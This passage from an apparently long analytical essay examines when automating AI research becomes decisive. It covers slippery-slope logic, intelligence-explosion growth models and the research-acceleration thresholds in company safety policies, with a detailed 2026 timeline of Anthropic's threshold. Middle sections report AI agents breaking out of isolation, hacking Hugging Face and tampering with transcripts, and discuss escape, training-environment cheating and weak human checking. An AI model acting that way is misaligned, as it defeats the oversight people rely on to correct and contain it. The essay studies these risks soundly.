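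The slippery-slope warning is a fallacy if its only support is that nobody can say exactly where to stop. That repeats the heap paradox, and people often stop partway along a smooth range. It is also wrong to treat a chain of likely steps as inevitable. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of following the one before, the chance of all ten happening is only about 35%. Someone who would otherwise put the risk at 5% might still consider 35% a good reason to refuse the first step.

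The legal scholar Eugene Volokh defends this weaker claim in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). He defines a slippery slope as any case in which a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that *others* will make one you oppose. The question is therefore whether other people will draw a line between the two decisions, not whether a sensible one exists.

Volokh finds such slopes unlikely among fully rational voters with single-peaked preferences, meaning they like an option less the further it is from their favourite. Suppose 30% of voters want no street cameras, 40% want cameras whose tapes the police soon erase, and 30% want cameras with permanent archives and face recognition. The middle group can vote with the third to install the cameras, then with the first to block permanent archives and face recognition, which keeps the policy at the middle option.

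In his other example, 20% oppose all cameras, 20% want only the limited kind, and 60% favour face recognition. But 30% of the last two groups think that any cameras cost too much. A proposal to go straight to face recognition fails with 42% of the vote, while a proposal for limited cameras passes with 56%. Once the city has paid for the cameras, the objection to their cost disappears, and face recognition passes with 60%. No one has changed their principles or confused one policy with the other. Those who wanted only limited cameras helped bring about what they most opposed, because some voters who were against buying cameras preferred face recognition to limited use once the city had bought them.

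The same thing could happen in a laboratory. A company might set up computers, permissions and monitoring for agents on the understanding that a person will approve each result. Once that expensive setup is done, dropping the approval saves money. Some managers who disliked agents at first may now think that paying people to check them combines the disadvantages of both arrangements. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, an excerpt from the same article, describes a related way a middle position can fail: a nuanced rule takes too much effort to apply. The US Supreme Court came within one vote of abandoning the obscenity exception to free speech protection, partly because the test for obscenity seemed so hard to administer. Deciding which of an agent's thousands of actions need a person's approval could be similarly tiresome.

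In other mechanisms Volokh describes, a first step can change what people consider normal, strengthen the groups that want more, or be so small that busy people reasonably ignore it. None of these makes the next step certain, and all of them depend on facts about the people involved. Someone who warns about handing debugging to AI therefore needs to explain how that would make a later handover cheaper, more acceptable or harder to notice. Without that explanation, the warning gives little reason to keep debugging by hand.

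Fear of a slippery slope may lead people to reject a good first step because they doubt they can stop later. Volokh's remedy is a dependable limit on later steps. For example, a constitutional right to own guns could make some gun owners more willing to accept registration, since they would no longer fear that it would lead to confiscation. Similarly, someone who welcomes AI help with experiments but dreads a laboratory without people would have less reason to oppose that help if they trusted a rule against such laboratories.

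## Candidates for a natural line

Anyone who thinks that AI research itself changes at some point in the series of handovers has to say where, and people have suggested at least six places. For humanity to use one of them as the line for a decision, something important would have to change there, people would have to be able to see it at the time, and it would have to still lie ahead. No candidate clearly meets all three conditions.

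### Most of the code, then most of the judgement

The easiest line to put a date on is the point at which AI writes most of the code. Anthropic passed it between February 2025 and May 2026, and anyone with the company's records could have identified the month. But research doesn't change when the share goes from 49% to 51%. By Amdahl's law, the gain depends on how much of people's time AI saves, and faster coding may save little of the time it takes to come up with good ideas. A commenter on Kwa's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic described testing product ideas faster than before but finding good ones about as often.

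A nearby point, when agents began to write more code than people could read closely, probably matters more. Nobody recorded when this happened. Engineers can't read eight times as fast as they did in 2024, but at Anthropic they merge eight times as much code.

Research judgement is a better candidate. People still set priorities and interpret results, and these tasks make up a growing share of their remaining work. A model that matched people at both would remove a major constraint on the pace of research. It would also remove a company's main reason for leaving research decisions to people, which is that people make better decisions.

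However, judgement involves several skills. Models already choose experiments more efficiently than experts when people have fixed the problem and the scoring rule, but they are still worse than people at picking the better of two proposals. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a policy paper whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, describes more contrasts of this kind. One automated system generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. Yet GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's own research that experienced people can complete in hours or days. AI has therefore passed this line for only some choices.

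It may also be hard to tell when AI crosses this line for the choices that matter most. A decision about what to work on for the next year takes about a year to judge, and companies seldom pursue the rejected plan for comparison.

### Sending the researchers home

Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, asks how much output a sector would lose if all its people stopped work. Tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle without people, so farm output would fall by 100%, just as it would have in the year 1000. Without the machines, yields would probably fall by well over 90%. The two losses add up to much more than 100% because people and machines make each other more productive. A large contribution from machines therefore doesn't show that they could do the work without people.

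Cotra's first milestone, "adequacy", is the point at which removing all the people would no longer stop the work, because AI systems could make some progress alone, however slowly. At the second, "parity", removing the AI systems would slow the work more than removing the people would. At the third, "supremacy", removing the people would speed up the work.

Adequacy is a real change in the process, because AI research would no longer stop if the people left. But the first adequate system might consist of tens of thousands of agents that write huge amounts of terrible code and advance the field a little over several years. No company would hand its research to such a system, so nobody would find out that it could do the job. In April 2026 Cotra thought that agents left alone would get stuck and that progress would halt within weeks, though she would not have been totally shocked to learn that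 AI was already adequate. Even a company that sent everyone home for a week would learn little, since the agents might do well that week and get stuck the next month.

Parity compares two losses, and nothing in particular happens to the research when they become equal. Cotra's definition of full automation has the same weakness. She imagines that the leading AI company fires all its technical staff, and counts its research as fully automated if progress on relevant benchmarks slows by less than 25%. A company that slowed by 25% would need 16 months to make a year's progress. At 24% it would need only slightly less time, but its research would count as fully automated. Cotra calls the figure "pretty arbitrary". She still thinks a precise definition is useful, because for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can double or triple the forecast.

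In April Cotra expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years after that, and supremacy within another year. After METR reported in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, she wrote that, on a naive extrapolation, superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. AI has almost certainly not reached parity or supremacy yet, but it may already have reached adequacy.

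Research could also change a great deal before any company can do without its human researchers. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report for missing the possibility that AI would substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gives one reason to expect this. When AI can do 95% of the tasks, all the researchers can move to the other 5%, which then get 20 times as much human effort as before. The company might then be making the fastest progress in its history while still employing all its researchers.

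### A thousand approvals a day

Many people would draw the line at the last human "in the loop", meaning the last person who must approve what the AI systems do before it takes effect. This line looks easy to see because a company either requires that approval or doesn't.

Suppose an engineer has to approve every change that agents make to the code for training the next model. The agents submit a thousand changes a day, which leaves less than 29 seconds for each in an eight-hour day, and the engineer approves them all without reading any. The company can truthfully say that a human approves everything, but if it replaced the engineer with a program that automatically approved every change, the next model would come out the same.

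Cotra describes a similar case in chess. A person who teams up with a computer can hold their own against another computer by accepting every move their partner suggests, but they contribute nothing to the play, and removing them would not change the team's moves. In the laboratory, too, the important shift came earlier, as the engineer went from reading every change to reading some, and then none.

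Reading only some of the changes can still be useful. Suppose the engineer reads ten a day, chosen at random, and recognises every bad one. If 1% of all changes are bad, the engineer has an 87% chance of finding at least one within 20 working days, and can then investigate the rest. But if the agents make just one disastrous change in that time, the chance of catching it is only 1%. Someone who samples the work can control common faults and still have almost no chance of catching a rare one, so whether a person is really in the loop depends on what could go wrong.

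The engineer who reads nothing still provides some safeguards. They know the agents are running, can stop them if someone reports trouble, and may be held responsible if things go badly. A company that abolished the post would lose these safeguards, but it could keep them without the thousand approvals by giving someone the authority to halt the agents.

Companies have good reason to let human checking lapse. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Cotra said that checking everything slows the research down, while not checking gives AI systems the power to take over. She hopes for techniques that would make it safe to rely on the systems' output. Until those exist, each cut in checking speeds up the work immediately but adds a risk that may not show for a long time.

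Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, writes of the time until people are "functionally out of the loop". This is a more meaningful line than the end of formal approval, but it's much harder to see, because an approval looks the same whether or not the person giving it has read what they're approving. Companies may have already passed this line for some routine code, but people apparently still decide whether to begin a large training run.

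### What people cannot understand or undo

A fifth suggestion is the point at which people lose either the ability to understand what the AI systems have done or the separate ability to reverse it.

People never fully understood the networks they trained, so there is no complete understanding to lose. They do understand much of the process around the networks, such as why a training method has a certain step and what its designers tried first. Chan and colleagues warn that as people take less part in AI research, they could lose the opportunities and expertise they need to find and fix problems. This loss happens gradually, and at different times for different people. A company might notice it only when an experienced researcher leaves and nobody else can explain a result.

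AI systems won't necessarily understand the process any better than people do. Lermen suggests that new models could learn to cheat in training environments designed by less capable earlier models, which would not have foreseen the tricks. In that case, neither the people nor the older models would know that the training had gone wrong.

Reversal is technically simple as long as the company keeps its old models and code. It can delete a bad successor and return to the previous version, although that gets harder as customers and staff come to rely on the new one. If engineers have forgotten how to work without agents, they might need months of retraining before the company could stop using them. That would be very disruptive, but people could still choose to do it.

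Some events can't be undone. Once a model has copied itself to computers that its developer doesn't control, the developer can't recall it by deleting its own copy. In the Hugging Face incident, according to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI had about 1,200 agents working on security tests in isolation from each other. The agents set up a makeshift message board, got unauthorised access to the internet, broke into Hugging Face's systems to get private information and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Chan and colleagues fear that more capable systems could keep operating outside their developers' computers, in networks that would be hard to contain.

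A lasting escape of this kind would be a sharp natural line, because until then a company could still shut the system down. But agents that tamper with transcripts are trying to avoid detection, so an escape might go unnoticed. It could also happen when only a modest part of AI research is automated. An escape would mark a loss of human control over AI, which may not coincide with any stage in the handover of research.

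Mowshowitz uses "Point of No Return" for the time after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. He expects people to lose that ability gradually rather than through a single yes-or-no decision. He considers it unlikely but realistic that humanity could pass this point in 2027.

### Growth that sustains itself

The last candidate is the point where AI progress keeps accelerating even if the company hires nobody and buys no more computers. Better AI software does more research, which leads to better software, but good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Progress accelerates once the gains from better software outweigh this growing difficulty. Eth and Davidson call this acceleration a software intelligence explosion.

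They illustrate it with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough to run two such researchers on the same computers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need three months for the first six, and four researchers need four and a half months for the next 18. Each doubling takes longer than the last, and progress fizzles out. If the second doubling instead takes three papers and the third takes four and a half, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1.1 months. Later doublings in this example keep getting shorter, and their total never exceeds eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the number of researchers doubles each time, so progress speeds up as long as the number of papers needed for each doubling grows less than twofold.

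Eth and Davidson assume that AI does all the research. A small extension of the same model covers the case in which people still do part of it. Let *S* be the level of the software and *E* the research effort, and let software grow at the proportional rate

growth rate = *E*^*a* × *S*^(−*b*)

The number *a* measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and *b* how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI supplies a share *f* of the effort and human effort stays fixed, then *E* = *S*^*f* in suitable units, because better software supplies more AI labour from the same computers. Putting this into the first formula gives

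growth rate = *S*^(*af* − *b*)

As *S* rises, the growth rate rises only if *af* > *b*. If *r* is *a*/*b*, this condition becomes *f* > 1/*r*. The ratio *r* is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. When AI does everything, *f* is 1 and the condition is *r* > 1, as in Eth and Davidson's account.

The table takes *a* as 1 and shows how much the pace of progress changes each time software doubles.

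| *r* | Share AI must supply | Change in pace if AI supplies 50% | If 90% | If 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | more than 67% | −11% | +18% | +26% |
| 1.2 | more than 83% | −21% | +5% | +12% |
| 0.8 | no share is enough | −41% | −22% | −16% |

If *r* is 1.5, progress could become self-sustaining while people are still doing almost a third of the research, so the last human would be removed only after that point. If *r* is 0.8, progress would slow down even if the company dismissed everyone, which makes removing the last human much less important than it sounds.

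The size of *r* is therefore crucial, but the evidence on it is poor. Eth and Davidson report central estimates of 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve a certain kind of logic puzzle. Allowing for improvements that these figures leave out, they guess that *r* is between 1 and 4 for AI software as a whole. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists a later estimate of 1.89 for language models, with a range from 1.07 to 3.21. Most of the central estimates exceed 1, but several of the ranges extend below it.

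Passing the line may not transform everything at once, and progress can be fast without passing it. Suppose software's first doubling under full automation takes a month. Eth and Davidson calculate that with an *r* of 0.7, the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, yet AI would still improve about thirtyfold in the first year. With an *r* of 3, the next three doublings would take 19, 12 and fewer than 8 days.

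The distance to the line depends on *f*, which nobody measures directly. Epoch AI suggests tracking the fraction of its listed research tasks that AI has automated. Anthropic has something close to this for its own work. According to Tadepalli, it sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted by staff time, but published only totals. Chan and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's count, the share that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If that share kept rising by five points a month, it would pass 67% around April 2027 and 83% that summer. The steady rise is only a guess, and the 26% leaves out AI's contribution to tasks that people supervise closely, so *f* may already be higher. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably approaching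 it.

The formula also assumes, perhaps too generously, that extra AI labour can partly make up for a shortage of human work. If the tasks cannot replace each other at all, Amdahl's law applies, and even a 1% share of human work must eventually limit how fast the research can go.

In Tadepalli's model, tasks are poor substitutes for each other, and automating any fixed share of them is not enough. AI must become more capable, so that the share of tasks only people can do keeps shrinking, and at the same time more efficient, so that the same computers do more research. Both improvements have to be fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster, but research is held up by the tasks only people can do. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of computing is spread over more and more tasks, leaving less for each.

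Both rates have to exceed 1 on a scale like that of *r*. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability, based on METR's time horizons, and 1.07 for efficiency, which is barely enough. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both rates exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws, though he warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion. Knowing better how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than everything else combined, and existing estimates of it differ tenfold. In this model, the position of the line depends on how fast the handovers follow each other and how fast the software improves meanwhile, so it does not fall at any particular handover.

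### The objection from limited computers

Researchers need computers to test their ideas as well as to run their AI assistants. A million automated researchers sharing a fixed supply of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. Tadepalli leaves this limit out of his model, and past estimates of *r* may not reflect it, because companies were buying far more computing power during the years the estimates cover. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the extra experiments.

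The formula Kwa used for the speed of research, labour^0.55 × computation^0.45, shows how much this could matter. With *a* set to 1 and computation fixed, better software raises research effort only through labour, so the condition becomes 0.55*f* > 1/*r*. Full automation then meets the condition only if *r* is above 1.82. But better software can also reduce the computation each experiment needs. If that falls as fast as *S* rises, the same chips run proportionally more experiments, and the condition becomes 0.55*f* + 0.45 > 1/*r*. With *r* at 1.5, AI would then have to supply only 39% of the labour, whereas without the reduction even full automation would not be enough.

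The estimates in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) range from labour easily replacing computing power in AI research to labour not replacing it at all. Chan and colleagues interpret this evidence to mean that software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they do. Small experiments can mislead, and if companies train models vastly larger than today's, tests on a model the size of GPT-3 may reveal little about them. But Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. They add that abundant AI labour could find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, and favour kinds of research that need few large runs.

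A second reply is that the supply of computers won't stay fixed. Forethought, a research organisation, estimates a chance of about 50% that the software loop can sustain acceleration by itself, about 65% for a loop in which AI also improves chip designs, and about 80% for one in which AI also helps to make more chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy with fully automated software research and only 5% automation elsewhere, and growth became explosive within six years. But factories take years to build, so a line that depends on them is much further off than one that depends on software.

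*Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra 2026) describes the same division among people who think about the consequences of automated science. Some expect software alone to produce vastly superhuman AI within months. Others expect the feedback loop to require automated factories and power stations too, and therefore to take years. A third group expects no take-off, and perhaps thinks automation will only maintain a pace of progress that would otherwise have slowed.

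Time is a separate limit. Training a large model can take three months or more, which would limit a company that trains each generation from scratch to four a year at most, however fast its researchers think. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, proves that progress cannot reach infinity by a fixed date unless the time round the loop shrinks towards zero. The simple formula above predicts such a date once *f* exceeds 1/*r*, but Ord shows that this result depends on the choice of formula. If the growth rate instead rises by a fixed amount with every doubling, progress accelerates for ever without reaching infinity. He expects a period of such growth to end when developers can no longer shorten the loop. Chan and colleagues note that developers can postpone that by improving one model repeatedly after its main training. Neither limit removes the line, though each could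 make what follows less dramatic.

### Lossy self-improvement

AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that the loop will strengthen itself for long. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects), he accepts that models have become central to AI development but expects friction to offset the gains, so that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

Lambert gives three reasons. First, agents are good at improving one score, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together without making anything else worse. In the later stages of training, he says, over 90% of the challenge lies in the last 1–3% of performance. Second, each additional agent adds less, partly because copies of similar models tend to have similar ideas. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some can use 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Third, people will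 keep arguing over who gets computing power. Lambert thinks this will slow progress only slightly, but he doubits that any company would leave billions of dollars' worth of computing entirely to AI.

The first two reasons fit into the growth formula. Work too broad for agents keeps *f* down, duplicated ideas lower *a*, and systems that become more complicated as they improve raise *b*. So Lambert is predicting that the loop will stay below the line, which is compatible with a line existing. His experience of training models is relevant evidence, but he doesn't estimate any of the three numbers.

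Agents can also write tasks for other agents, which is already common at OpenAI. Lambert expects these agents to run into the same shortage of good tasks. The weak-supervision agents at Anthropic did settle on similar ideas when left alone, but giving each agent a one-sentence hint was enough to vary their ideas.

METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled is harder for Lambert to explain, because sustaining a faster pace takes ever more help from AI as the easy ideas run out. If AI is now the main cause of the doubling, as METR believes, friction has not yet cancelled the gains. Lambert could reply that he expected 2026 to feel like a huge step, and that linear progress can speed up once and then continue at the new rate. One doubling is not enough to show which view is right. A second doubling without a matching rise in staff and computing power would be strong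 evidence against his view.

### Why the most important line may show only afterwards

The two easiest lines to see are the point at which AI writes most of the code and the end of formal approval, but little may change at either. Parity in judgement would change a lot, but it would come at different times for different kinds of choice. Adequacy, a lasting escape and self-sustaining growth are real changes in what the process can do. Of these, self-sustaining growth matters most to whether people can decide in time, because the intervals between all later milestones shrink after it.

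Unfortunately, almost nothing changes at the moment of crossing. With *r* at 1.5 and *a* at 1, software growth slows by half a per cent with each doubling when AI supplies 66% of the effort, and speeds up by about 1% when it supplies 68%. Similarly, nothing sudden happens when the control rod in Yudkowsky's reactor passes the critical position. If AI's share rises by one point per doubling from there, the pace is only 11% higher after five doublings. At Eth and Davidson's rough 2025 estimate of four doublings a year, that would take more than a year, and METR's methods could not reliably detect so small a change. If the share instead rises by 15 points per doubling, the pace is about 70% higher after three doublings, which would be noticeable, but by then AI would be doing all the work.

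These figures leave out the immediate gain from each handover. Giving AI another task can speed up research on either side of the line, as can hiring people or buying chips, so METR's doubling could be the start of self-sustaining growth or a large boost that will fade. To find out directly, a company would have to freeze its staff and computing power long enough to see whether progress still accelerated, while its rivals carried on.

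METR recognised the present acceleration only about a year after it began, and could not determine how large it was. Confirming a sustained rise would take even more data, and each month spent collecting it would bring more progress than the last. People who want to decide before crossing this line will have to agree on a rule based on an earlier, cruder sign, and act on that.

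## Company thresholds and the one Anthropic crossed in 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a rule of this kind, which sets the point at which AI's part in the company's own research would call for stronger precautions. Each company decides for itself whether it has reached that point, and Anthropic declared on November 10, 2026 that it had. Its case is the best available test of whether a written threshold can make automating AI research a deliberate decision instead of a gradual drift.

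### What the three companies measure

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, sets a threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met if Anthropic determines either that its models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or that AI progress has undergone a "dramatic acceleration", probably because of the automation of AI research.

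The second route has three conditions. First, Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Second, it must be plausible that automation, rather than, say, hiring or extra computers, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Third, the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

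Anthropic defines a doubling as two ordinary years of progress in a single year. Suppose that in an ordinary year a company triples the computation it uses and finds methods that get three times as much out of the same computation. Together these make a ninefold increase. Yearly gains multiply, so a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity.

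Some of these conditions are much easier to meet than others. Progress has to double, but its link to automation only has to be plausible, and a forecast can replace an observation. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the conditions are met, because the policy makes everything depend on what "we determine".

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if OpenAI can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep that up for several months.

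Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework sets one level for accelerating AI development and another for automating it. The company reaches the first if it has used a model to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. It reaches the second if a model can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Both companies revise these documents, so the details may have changed since 2025.

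| Threshold | Replacing people | Speeding up progress | What the company undertakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | All research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | Double the baseline, observed or expected | Security, monitoring and alignment work, and outside review; a pause only in certain competitive situations |
| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | A mid-career assistant for every researcher | None | Stronger security |
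| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | A superhuman research scientist | Five times the 2024 pace, for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Any team improving AI, at comparable cost | Substantially faster than historical rates | Tighter security and a review of the case for safety |

A company whose progress had exactly doubled while it kept all its researchers could meet Anthropic's threshold. It would probably also meet Google DeepMind's acceleration level, but it would be far from OpenAI's Critical level. The three companies could therefore agree on all the facts about a laboratory and still disagree about whether it had crossed a threshold.

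A test of whether AI can replace researchers can miss a large acceleration that comes before full automation. A test of whether AI has sped up research avoids this problem, but it requires choosing a baseline and estimating how much of the change is due to AI. OpenAI's High level is about how much AI helps each researcher. A company can ask its staff about this, but people judge their own speed badly. None of the three tests directly addresses autonomy, or what a model can do without supervision, which Anthropic initially focused on but later moved away from.

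### How Anthropic's wording changed

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation but none for AI research. Autonomous replication and adaptation is roughly a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep itself running there. In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded this threshold to a checkpoint for further testing because it had concluded that such abilities, at the levels it first considered, did not need the next tier of safeguards. It then added a threshold for AI systems that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 it split that threshold into two, one for fully automating entry-level AI research and the other for dramatically accelerating progress.

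Anthropic's models soon came close to the entry-level threshold. In October 2025 Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published a report on the risk of harmful autonomous actions by Anthropic's models, as practice for duties that would apply only after a model reached a threshold that none had yet reached. SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it knew when it released Claude Opus 4.5 that later models would be close to its threshold for autonomous AI research. Anthropic had therefore promised to report on the risk of sabotage by each new frontier model, and it published such a report on Opus 4.6 on February 11, 2026.

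Thirteen days later Anthropic replaced the whole policy and dropped the entry-level threshold. The new threshold concerned AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large teams of top researchers. Business Today (2026) described one of the threshold's benchmarks as compressing years of scientific progress into a fraction of the time. A model that could do everything a new recruit does would have met the old threshold but might fall well short of the new one.

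The rewrite also dropped Anthropic's earlier promise that, whatever other developers did, it would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic now argues that the risk to society depends on all developers together. It says that if one paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic said that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. The policy therefore separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

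Anthropic still promises to delay development in two cases. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until it matches their precautions. In any other case, it "would strongly consider" pausing.

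The argument against pausing alone has some merit, because a pause by one company may change little except which company is ahead. But the two promises don't cover what seems the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and not all of them are careful. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on Mowshowitz's newsletter, called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

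Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it changed how it would apply the threshold for automated research, and described the change as mostly a clarification. The July revision addressed a question raised in discussion. Suppose good ideas have become so hard to find that progress would have fallen to half its old pace, but help from AI keeps it at that old pace. The speed-up factor is then 2, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided this would not meet the threshold, because the rising difficulty might keep cancelling out the growing help from AI. It said it wanted to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

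That choice makes sense for anyone worried about an explosion in capabilities, but less so for anyone worried about the handover itself. A company that would lose half its progress without AI depends on it heavily, whether or not its overall rate of progress is rising. Under the July wording, a company could hand nearly all its research to AI without ever meeting the second test, as long as progress stayed steady, though it might then meet the first.

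Rewriting a threshold as models approach it also invites suspicion. Anthropic's threshold for help with new biological and chemical weapons once covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers. Since May 2026 it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic says its models may significantly help such attackers but do not meet the new definition. Anthropic also revised its threshold for AI research, but crossed the revised one soon afterward.

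### The February and August risk reports

The new policy requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months. In the first, published in February, the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed the section on automated research in May and criticized Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in its staff survey as a "no". METR accepted the report's conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone. Six months later, Anthropic met its threshold through the kind of acceleration it had overlooked.

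Anthropic published its second report on August 14, covering its models as of July 15, the earliest date the policy allowed. The report runs to 186 pages, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary. Anthropic stated that AI had made its research "significantly faster" but had not yet doubled its speed, and that the company had not met the threshold. A Benzinga story carried by Webull reported that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low but was less confident in that rating than before. Its most concrete tests had become too easy to register improvements.

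Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up it saw in 2025, but it also believed that its models had become a key reason the faster trend continued. This complicates any search for a date, because the pace could have risen for one reason and stayed high for another.

The private version of the report, which METR read, was less reassuring. According to Brinsa, its central estimate of the acceleration was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private figures for one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

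The public statement was technically correct, since 1.97 is less than 2. But nobody can measure the pace of AI progress to within 2%, and METR's later estimate for Anthropic ranged from about 1.3 to 3. Someone who read only the public report would have assumed that Anthropic was some way below its threshold, when the private report showed that the company could not tell which side it was on.

Anthropic had still disclosed a good deal. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wrote that his initial scepticism about these reports had been wrong, since the company was revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose. Outsiders also became better able to check the company's claims during the autumn. For a short assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 published on September 1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could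 edit the text. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the private report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it redacted nothing. For the November review of automated research, METR could also use interviews and internal data. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, has been able to request an outside review since April, but The Next Web noted in August that it had not done so.

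### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, on October 26. In it, the company warned that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its own development "until after it has occurred". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interpreted the core of the business plan as having AI build better AI ("closing the loop"), with a warning that Anthropic would otherwise lose to its rivals.

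The company amended the prospectus on November 2, acknowledging that it had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration until afterwards. A week earlier, it had described this as a hypothetical risk. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-driven acceleration, based on internal estimates and its expectations for future models, but it had not yet designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

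Three days later METR published its assessment that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, along with its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report. METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

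In an essay on November 6, Cotra compared METR's findings with the wording of the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She summarised the test as two questions, whether progress was twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and whether automation was a plausible cause. By METR's estimates, the answer to both was yes. The policy's test also includes whether the trend is likely to lead to further acceleration, and Cotra argued that the gains could compound very quickly. She had not seen the redacted evidence, but as an outsider she could still apply the rule to published findings and reach an answer before the company gave its own.

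Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's research staff. On November 10, Anthropic amended the prospectus again. It wrote that it had "made a determination" that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and not on its observations of current models. It also removed the sentence stating that no current model exceeded the threshold.

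Zinner points out that the two documents can both be true despite their apparent contradiction, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. It is also unclear what had changed since November 2. In those eight days METR published its findings and Anthropic released a new model, but the company presumably knew about both beforehand.

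### A public answer and an uncertain date

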